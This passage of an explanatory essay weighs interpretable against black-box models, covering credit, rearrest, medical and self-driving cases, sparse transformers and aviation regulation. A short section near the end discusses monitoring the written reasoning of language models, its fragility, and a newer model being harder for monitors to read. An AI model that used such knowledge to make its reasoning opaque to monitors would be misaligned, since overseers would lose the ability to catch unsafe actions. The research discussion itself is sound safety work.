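The first part is called approximation error and the second estimation error. Restricting the choice to interpretable models can never reduce approximation error, because every interpretable model also belongs to the wider class. The restriction increases approximation error if the best model of all is one that nobody can read. Estimation error often shrinks, because a developer choosing among fewer and simpler models is less likely to pick one that fits the quirks of the training data.

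Suppose, with invented figures, that the best possible black box would misjudge 11% of a bank's applicants and the best possible interpretable model 12%. With 2,000 training records, limited data adds three points to the black box's error and one point to the interpretable model's. If the extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, a standard rate in this theory, the comparison changes as the bank collects more data:

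| Training records | Black box | Interpretable model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| 8,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 200,000 | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The restriction to interpretable models lowers the bank's error with 2,000 records, makes no difference with 8,000 and raises the error with 200,000. That increase is still smaller than the one-point difference between the two best models. If those two models were equally accurate, the interpretable model would never do worse.

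Dziugaite and colleagues mention an exception that favours black boxes. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, the class's extra error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of records instead of its square root. A black box might then need far fewer records to catch up than the table suggests.

Interpretability can also require more computing time. Consider a rule that flags anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. The rule is readable if the lists are short, but computer scientists have shown that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can reliably find a good one. An algorithm can quickly find an equivalent rule if the rule is allowed to take another form, which flags anyone who passes a long series of checks by meeting at least one of three conditions in each. With 23 yes-or-no inputs there are 46³, or 97,336, possible checks, so the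 rule may be far too long to read. A team that insists on the readable form might have to settle for a worse model because it cannot find the best one.

In this theory, every model is either interpretable or not, regardless of who judges it or what the training data are. The theory therefore does not cover a credit officer who rejects a finished model because one of its curves seems odd.

### Why a good simple model often exists

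The theory leaves open how much worse the best interpretable model is. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that the difference is often small because so many models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. For a class of models F, a training loss L and a small margin θ,

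Rashomon set = every f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F

Suppose that 1% of the models in a class belong to the Rashomon set, and that 500 models in the class are simple enough to read. If the simple models were scattered at random, the chance that none of them was in the Rashomon set would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Before searching, a bank could therefore be nearly certain that an accurate simple model existed. If only one model in 100,000 belonged to the set, the chance that the set contained a simple model would be about 0.5%.

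Semenova and colleagues accept that simple models are not a random sample. A second argument replaces the assumption of randomness with two others: every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model changes its loss only slightly. That simple model must then be almost as accurate. To illustrate closeness, a staircase function with N steps can stay within (M − m)/2N everywhere of a curve that rises steadily from m to M. For a curve that runs from −1 to 2 on the log-odds scale, five steps are enough to stay within 0.3 and ten within 0.15.

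Both arguments rest on assumptions that a team usually cannot check for its own data. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign that the Rashomon set may be large, and so worth searching for an interpretable model: several different methods score about the same on the dataset. Running standard methods to check this is much easier than optimising under a limit on complexity. But similar scores would be weak evidence if all the methods were black boxes, since XGBoost and a neural network might both have found a pattern too complicated for any short model.

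They also increased model complexity on 52 public datasets by allowing deeper decision trees or higher-degree polynomials. In every dataset, the training error of the best model fell at first, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio began to shrink. They found that this turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, suggest that noisy outcomes are one reason Rashomon ratios are often large in fields such as lending and criminal justice. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses her job. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) sets out the argument. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample of data to the next, so complicated models do noticeably worse on held-out cases than on training cases. An analyst who sees this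 switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share come close to the best one.

If this is right, interpretability should cost least where outcomes are hardest to predict.

### Rearrest and loan default

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS in 2018 on the records of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years in about 65% of cases. A logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right in about 67%. Neither did much better than guessing that nobody would be arrested again, which would have been right in about 55%.

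The comparison with COMPAS was not quite even, because Dressel and Farid trained their model on people from the same county, while the company behind COMPAS had developed its score elsewhere. A better test is to compare the two-input model with a more flexible one trained on the same Broward records. Dressel and Farid tried a black box with seven inputs, and it did no better.

Rudin's group produced an even simpler model from these records. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. These three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge could memorise them and see what they leave out, such as how long ago the offences took place.

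The result is similar in credit scoring. In its 2018 contest, FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model for its loan records and explain it, but Rudin's team entered the nested additive model described earlier. That model, XGBoost and plain logistic regression were too close in accuracy to rank, so XGBoost's ability to combine inputs gave it no measurable advantage on these records.

Both cases fit the argument from noise. They are also cases that supporters of interpretable models chose to publicise, so broader comparisons matter more.

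### Comparisons across many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated modern additive models to test the assumption that black boxes predict better. Billa et al. describe the results as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In an earlier study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, five of the same researchers compared five additive models with six traditional ones and found no strict trade-off. This is a fairly modest claim, because black boxes could still do better on some datasets, though not on all. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, for example, the black box did slightly better than the additive model.

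Billa et al. ran a much larger benchmark, with 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. They tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second. Four methods were tested on both, so the "sixteen" in their abstract are twelve different methods. All twelve are interpretable in some sense, so the study compares interpretable methods with one another, not with black boxes.

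The study still helps in judging other comparisons. When predicting quantities, the methods ranked in a fairly stable order, with EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) at the top. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's features did not reliably predict which method would do best. A bank that tried one decision tree and found it less accurate than XGBoost would therefore have learned little about how much accuracy it would have to give up for an interpretable model, because an additive model or a points score might have done better. Billa et al. also found that the methods designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train, which is consistent with Dziugaite and colleagues' warning about computing time.

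### When inputs interact

The benchmarks average over datasets, which hides some large differences. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) tested several kinds of additive model on six datasets, including one of hourly bike rentals. On the rentals, a linear model's typical error was 142 bikes. An EBM with one curve per input reduced this to 100, and adding terms for pairs of inputs reduced it to 49.

Koike attributes the difference to strong interactions between the inputs. Eight in the morning is presumably a busy hour on a working day and a quiet one on a Sunday, and a model that adds a curve for the hour to a curve for the day cannot express this. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, restricting a model to separate curves has a large approximation error on these data. The restriction hardly mattered on a diabetes survey, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 and the EBM with pairs had 0.831.

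Adding pairs makes a model harder to read. The EBM software adds up to five pair terms per input by default, so for the bike data, which have 13 inputs, a person might have to examine 13 curves and 65 coloured grids. Koike also complains that the shapes are often too irregular to check against what people know about the subject. He therefore built a model, BAM, from a limited number of smooth bumps, each of which depends on at most two inputs. With 15 bumps, its error on the bike data was 66.

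How much accuracy is lost to interpretability on these data therefore depends on what counts as interpretable. If the EBM with pairs qualifies, an error of 49 is possible, but requiring a model that fits in 15 simple pictures raises the error by about a third. Adding bumps to Koike's model generally made it more accurate, so a team can choose a point between these two options. The developer of one of the models produced these results and did not tune the competing models, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

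### Foundation models for tables

Much of the evidence for interpretable models comes from comparisons with XGBoost and random forests. A newer kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, may be harder to match. Its developers train a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it a real table and a new case, and it predicts the outcome without further training. TabPFN, the first well-known example, could handle 1,000 records in 2022. By 2025 a newer version could handle 50,000 and matched combinations of conventional models that had taken four hours to tune.

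Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to improve an EBM. Their method first fits TabPFN to a dataset. For each record, a second program then hides different combinations of inputs and tracks how the prediction changes, to find the groups of two or three inputs that matter jointly. The groups found most often become extra terms in the EBM. The developer can then discard TabPFN, since the EBM makes predictions on its own.

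They ranked six models by accuracy on small datasets with numerical outcomes. A rank of 1 would mean a model was the most accurate on every dataset.

| Model | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four chosen interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM (an older type of additive model) with the same interactions | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

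The EBM beat XGBoost but not TabPFN, so the foundation model seems to have reopened a gap. Ranks do not show the size of that gap, because a model could come first every time by a tiny amount. All the datasets had fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than 10 inputs. In theory, restricting a model reduces its accuracy least on datasets like these, so a bank with 200,000 records might see a larger difference.

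Jia and colleagues also varied the number of interactions from one to eight. Their method most clearly outperformed the usual way of choosing interactions when the EBM included only a few, which is when the model is easiest to read. But some of the terms it chooses involve three inputs, and these terms are hard to show in a single picture.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, took another approach and made part of the foundation model itself open to inspection. They started from TabICL, a model similar to TabPFN, and replaced its last step with a weighted average of past outcomes:

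prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here each y is 1 if that past borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights add up to one. The network gives more weight to borrowers it places closer to the applicant. In the simplest version, the five closest borrowers have equal weights and the rest have none. If three of the five defaulted, the predicted risk is 60%. A loan officer could look up all five files.

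Across 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the ordinary TabICL was right 83.3% of the time. The version that averages the closest past cases was right 82.8% of the time when Miftachov and colleagues let it choose how many cases to use, but it typically used about 12% of the training records. For a bank with 10,000 records, that would be around 1,200 borrowers behind each decision, too many for anyone to check. Using only five cases made the last step practical to inspect, but accuracy was 81.3%, about two percentage points below the ordinary TabICL.

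Even the five-case version is only partly interpretable. The officer can see which past borrowers the model treated as similar but not why, because the network that measures similarity is still a black box. Miftachov and colleagues looked for signs that the similarities made sense. In a diabetes dataset, the cases the model selected were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, which doctors regard as the main risk factors. This is encouraging, but it is an average over 154 patients, so a doctor could not use it to judge whether the matches for one patient were sensible.

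### Language models

Additive models and points scores are no use for predicting the next word of a text, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a word's effect depends heavily on the words around it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a transformer readable by removing most of its connections.

A transformer's weights determine how strongly each of its parts affects the others. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are in use, so anyone tracing one calculation soon encounters thousands of others. Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in their sparsest models only about one in a thousand was nonzero.

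They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do the task while every other part stayed fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on the task fell sharply, which is good evidence that the model relied on the circuit.

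One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it was single or double. A later part locates the earlier mark and copies its type.

The circuit for closing nested lists shows what a person can gain from reading a network. It estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model omit a bracket. When they tested this prediction, the sparse model made the mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading the sparse model had therefore revealed a fault in dense models that nobody could read.

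Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

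The sparse models are also not easy to read throughout. Gao and colleagues fully worked out circuits for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. More complex behaviour would produce much larger circuits. The researchers suggest that people may need automated help to understand these, and concede that some abilities of advanced models may have no simple description.

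*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in the sparse coding model and in another sparse model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights were individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable but does not reduce their disadvantages relative to dense models.

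Gao and colleagues also kept a dense model and trained a sparse one to imitate it, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect. Keeping the dense model would avoid the loss of capability, but the sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection that an imitation can differ from the original would apply.

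### The cost for different types of data

On tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as loan default or rearrest, a good interpretable model seems to lose very little accuracy, often too little for a test to detect. Tabular foundation models may have widened the gap slightly, though the evidence so far comes mostly from small datasets. When inputs interact strongly and the outcome is easier to predict, as with bike rentals, a model that fits a separate curve to each input can do much worse. Adding interaction terms recovers the accuracy but makes the model harder to read.

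Researchers disagree about whether prototype networks are as accurate as black boxes on photographs. Making every step of a language model readable currently takes so much computing that nobody could do it for a leading model. The design from Guide Labs needs far less computing, but it makes only the layer of concepts near the output readable.

### What a fair comparison must hold constant

Both models in a comparison should learn from the same records and predict the same outcome, which was not true of COMPAS and the two-input model. Both should also get the same amount of tuning. Schneider and colleagues sometimes had to leave the EBM on its default settings, so their comparison may make interpretable models look too weak. Koike used defaults for most of the models he compared with BAM, which may make BAM look too strong.

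The team should decide what counts as interpretable before it sees any results. Otherwise, a supporter of interpretable models could claim the accuracy of an EBM with 65 grids and the simplicity of one with 13 curves. For language models, the comparison should also give both models the same amount of computing, because a sparse model that equals a dense one after 100 times as much training has not matched it in practice.

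A team should pick its best interpretable model and its best black box using data separate from the final test set, then compare the two on that test set. If it tries twenty interpretable models on the test set and reports the highest score, some of that score will be luck. Two models with equal scores on held-out data can also differ in how well they work in use, as the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma showed.

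Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a bank compares two models on the 2,615 borrowers that Bücker and colleagues held out, and the models' predictions differ for 10% of them. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, so the bank could easily miss a real one-point loss of accuracy. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 15,000 borrowers, more than the whole FICO dataset contains.

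## Do safety-critical systems need abstractions people can understand?

A fair comparison on held-out data counts only mistakes on cases in the test set. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure or kill people, also have to worry about cases the test set lacks. One argument for interpretability is that people can foresee some of those cases if they understand the system's abstractions, the categories and features it uses to make sense of raw data such as pixels. Fair evidence supports the claim that this understanding helps developers find faults before release, but the evidence that it helps people notice mistakes while using a system is much weaker.

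### The cyclist detector

Molnar's self-driving car in *Importance of Interpretability*, whose neural network recognises cyclists mainly by their two wheels, illustrates an argument with four premises:

1. Training has given the network some internal notion of a cyclist, which may differ from the one people have.
2. Tests cover only some of the situations the car will meet on the road.
3. The network is likely to fail where its notion and the human one come apart, and the tests may include few such situations.
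4. An engineer who knows what the network's notion rests on can work out where some of those situations are.

An engineer who learned about the wheels might think of bicycles with side bags that partly cover them, and test the network on those.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one cyclist in 2,000 has bags that hide the wheels, and that the network misses half of these cyclists but only 1% of the rest. A random test on 10,000 cyclists would include about five with such bags. The network would miss two or three of them, which would probably go unnoticed among about 100 other misses. An engineer who already suspected the bags could photograph 200 cyclists with them and test the network on the photographs. It would miss about 100, compared with about two if the bags made no difference.

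The argument therefore gives good reason to think that understanding a system leads to better tests. Gao and colleagues similarly interpreted a circuit in a small language model, predicted that very long nested lists would cause errors, and confirmed this with a test. People who want to choose models by tested performance could accept this use of interpretability, because it makes their tests more demanding.

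Understanding a system does not guarantee that it is safe. Molnar writes that you would want to be 100% sure the detector's abstraction is free of errors, but an explanation cannot provide that certainty. Even if the wheels are the most important feature, the network may rely on others, so it could pass the test with side bags and still fail on a recumbent bicycle or in fog. A post-hoc explanation may also identify the wrong feature and lead the engineer to test the wrong thing.

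Premise 4 also depends on the engineer's imagination, because she has to get from "two wheels" to "side bags". She might also have thought of side bags after looking through photographs of unusual bicycles. Understanding the network is one way to find such cases, but how often it finds cases that other methods miss is an empirical question.

### A neural network that doctors never used

The best-known real example is the pneumonia network described earlier, which came from a mid-1990s project that aimed to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

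The project also tried a method that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the records, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous because it came from the intensive care that these patients usually received. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

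The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients or deleting asthma from its inputs. They still rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, in which case the network might have recommended not admitting them. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

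Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained several models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The most accurate was an early form of the EBM, with 46 terms that each use one input and 10 that each use two.

| Model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
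| Additive model | 0.854 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model with pairs roughly matched them. On these records, a hospital would no longer have had to give up accuracy to get a model that doctors could read and edit.

The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and anyone looking at its graphs could see this. The graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, also lists heart disease. The rule learner of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so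 the researchers' fear of further hidden patterns seems to have been justified.

Another graph revealed a gap in the data. The model treated all heart rates between 40 and 120 alike, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently considered such rates normal, and the dataset recorded them as zero. If a hospital later entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would be using a part of the curve based on no patient data. As with the side bags, someone who reads the curve knows which input to test.

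A held-out test would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care as the training patients. Patients with asthma died less often in these records, so correcting the model to treat asthma as dangerous would probably lower its AUC slightly on this data. A team that always chose the model with the highest AUC would therefore tend to choose the faulty one.

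This case is limited evidence, partly because Caruana and colleagues developed the kind of model that comes out best in it. Also, nobody established what the neural network had learned about asthma or tested it on real admissions, so the harm it would have done is only a plausible inference.

The researchers also discovered the asthma pattern by reading a different model trained on similar records. A hospital could likewise use a readable model to look for problems in its data, then repair and deploy a black box. But the readable model may miss something the black box has learned, as the rule learner missed chest pain.

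Reviewers are also most likely to catch patterns that surprise them. Asthma stood out because doctors know it is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. If special treatment had made asthma look half as dangerous as it is, the graph would still have shown asthma raising the risk, and a doctor might have approved the graph. Once doctors know that a term is wrong, they also have to decide what should replace it. They cannot learn from the records how asthma patients would fare without intensive care, because few went without it.

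Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) notes in later slides that the original model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. This is close to London's reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care. But London would require a trial for the new use, while Caruana would have experts inspect and edit the model first. A hospital could do both, and inspecting the model first would spare the patients in the trial from any faults the experts found.

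### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct what had happened inside the software because the software sorted objects into categories people can understand: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other".

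| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
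| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its category. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Each time the software changed Herzberg's category, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It had no goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that someone would cross there only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

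A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows how much the lost positions mattered. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the median judging by the lane widths, so she was crossing at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would be about 42 feet from the median when the car arrived, which is inside its lane. At 3.9 seconds the car was still 243 feet away and could have stopped in well under 200 feet, even within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking.

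The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

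The readable categories probably helped the investigators a lot. With the category and predicted path at each moment, they could see that changes of category were erasing the evidence of Herzberg's movement. If a single neural network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, they would have had the sensor recordings and the car's movements, but no readable record of the steps in between. The categories don't explain what in the sensor data made the software classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

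The investigation also identified specific repairs. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes, and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that, by its own assessment, the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

But the categories did not prevent the crash. The system was designed to discard earlier positions, so Uber's engineers did not need to interpret a neural network to know that it did. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between crosswalks. The company trained its operators for this. It therefore had the knowledge that premise 4 of the cyclist argument calls for, but did not build in an adequate safeguard.

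The categories may even have made things worse. A person pushing a bicycle fits two of them, and the prediction depended on the system choosing one and sticking to it. A cruder system that only tracked a moving object across the road might have braked in time.

Most of the NTSB's criticism concerned missing safeguards. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard version of the same Volvo model either stopped in time or slowed significantly before hitting it. The emergency braking would have worked even if nobody had understood the main system.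 The NTSB recommended safety plans, outside review of those plans and better monitoring of operators, but not a more interpretable system.

### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

The pneumonia researchers could study their models for as long as they liked, but a doctor or driver using a model has to notice when a particular output is wrong, often quickly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model makes this easier. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

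In the first experiment, some people saw a model that used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, half saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the model's predictions were the same in nearly every case, so differences in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

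For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those shown the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, which confirms that it was easier to understand. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-input model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on average its estimates were better than theirs.

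The researchers ended with two unusual one-bedroom apartments to test whether people would catch a serious mistake. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which they made up, had three. The model overpriced both because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights corrected its price less than people who saw a black box. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

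The later experiments changed one thing at a time to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did seeing the weights make people correct the mistake less? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | (original design) | Yes, for the apartment with three bathrooms |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes, for the same apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
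| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people, who then overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a one-line warning removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. In the first two experiments, the order of the tasks may also have contributed. People who could work out the model's high price wrote it down just before giving their own estimate, and may have stuck to it. People with a black box tended to guess that the model's price was lower than it was, and their guesses happened to be closer to a sensible price.

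In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the eight-input model did worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating prices. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it fits the idea that showing all the workings of a complicated model can be worse than showing none.

The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a fixed payment of at most $2.50, and they saw only a few unusual apartments. An experienced estate agent might have spotted the extra bathrooms at once and used the weights to work out how much to subtract. Results with experts can be different. The radiologists described earlier found lung lesions more accurately when the AI provided explanations. The experiments therefore show that readability can't be assumed to help without testing the people who will use the model, but not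 that readable models generally make people worse at catching mistakes.

Reading the model did not help the participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, but it helped the researchers design them, which supports the other side of the argument. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had read its weights and seen that it valued extra bathrooms too highly. As in the cyclist argument, knowing what the model relied on let them predict where it would fail. They write that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box.

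That suggests leaving the detailed study of a model's workings to developers, who have time to look for inputs on which it may fail. The people using it may need something much simpler, such as a warning that a case is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, hiding the main model's workings until a user asks for them, and having users write down their own estimate first. The warnings would only cover cases that the second model detects. A radiologist might have time to write down an estimate first, but the operator of a moving car would not.

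### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted aircraft collision avoidance from the need for interpretability because of its long record in use, which new AI systems lack. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said that users, organisations and authorities should have the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits and assumptions, and the meaning of its outputs. The level of explanation should suit the safety risk and the situation in which people use the system.

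Unlike Rudin's rule, EASA's framework does not call for a model whose every step a person can follow. Explanation is part of one of its four themes. Another, AI assurance, covers evidence that the system works safely and reliably in the conditions its developers intended it for. That includes tests of robustness, checks that the training data represent those conditions, and monitoring after release. The other two themes are human oversight, and ethics and public acceptance.

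EASA adjusts its demands to how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need formal approval at all. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the developer has to provide evidence in proportion to the risk. EASA also divides AI systems into levels by the role people play:

- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without any link to decisions.
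- Level 1 systems assist a person.
- Level 2 systems act automatically under a person's oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA's concept paper on AI separates explanations for people operating a system from explanations for development and for analysis after operations. The evidence from Tempe and the apartment experiments supports this separation. Investigators could use a second-by-second record of categories and predicted paths, but a pilot with a few seconds to react could not. At Level 3 there may be nobody present to read an explanation during a flight, so explanations for engineers and investigators would matter most.

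EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system's output too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Uber would have had trouble showing that its operator's role was realistic, since the operator had to watch a mostly reliable system alone. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at this task and get worse at it as the system fails less often.

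Much of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that a second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA released a new draft of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and invited comments until August 12.

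### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People can read this text, and a second program can check it for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is a valuable opportunity for safety. On difficult tasks a model may need the text as working memory, so the text can reveal what the model is about to do in time to stop it.

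They also warned that the opportunity is fragile, because changes in how developers train and design models could make the text less informative. They asked developers to measure how useful the text is for monitoring, and to consider the results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

This kind of monitoring uses text that the model already writes as it works, so developers do not have to rebuild the network as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models. A monitoring program also does not get bored or distracted like the operator in Tempe. But the text is not a complete record of the computation that produces the answer, so although developers can investigate a worrying passage, a harmless one does not prove that the model is safe.

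Keeping the text readable can also take more computing. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a smaller model, if allowed to reason for longer, could match a larger one while remaining easier to monitor. It called the extra computing a "monitorability tax". A company might accept this for a model that controls important equipment but not for one that drafts emails. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, was less readable to monitors than earlier models. Developers who rely on this kind of monitoring therefore have to measure readability again for each new model.

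## Are interpretable models fairer?

Reading a model can help people find discrimination, just as it helps engineers find hazards, because they can see what the model relies on. But the model's inputs and curves do not show how often it is wrong about women or about foreigners. Those error rates depend on who applies and how their cases turn out, so a team needs outcome data for each group. Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a readable model for screening welfare applications that the city designed with unusual care and then abandoned.

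### What a reviewer can see

Leaving race or sex out of a model does not stop it from discriminating. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, note that other inputs may be correlated with the missing trait, as ZIP code and income are with race.

Suppose a bank uses an additive model to predict default. A reviewer sees that living in certain postcodes adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default, and suspects that postcode is a proxy for race. The bank could delete the input or cap its effect at 0.1. It could also delete an input from a black box, which requires only a list of inputs, but the additive model's curves show which inputs have effects large enough to worry about. After deleting an input, the bank has to check the other curves again, because the retrained model may give more weight to another input correlated with race.

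Publishing a readable model can also settle whether it uses a protected trait. Because the formula for COMPAS was secret, Rudin and the journalists at ProPublica could disagree about whether it depended on race.

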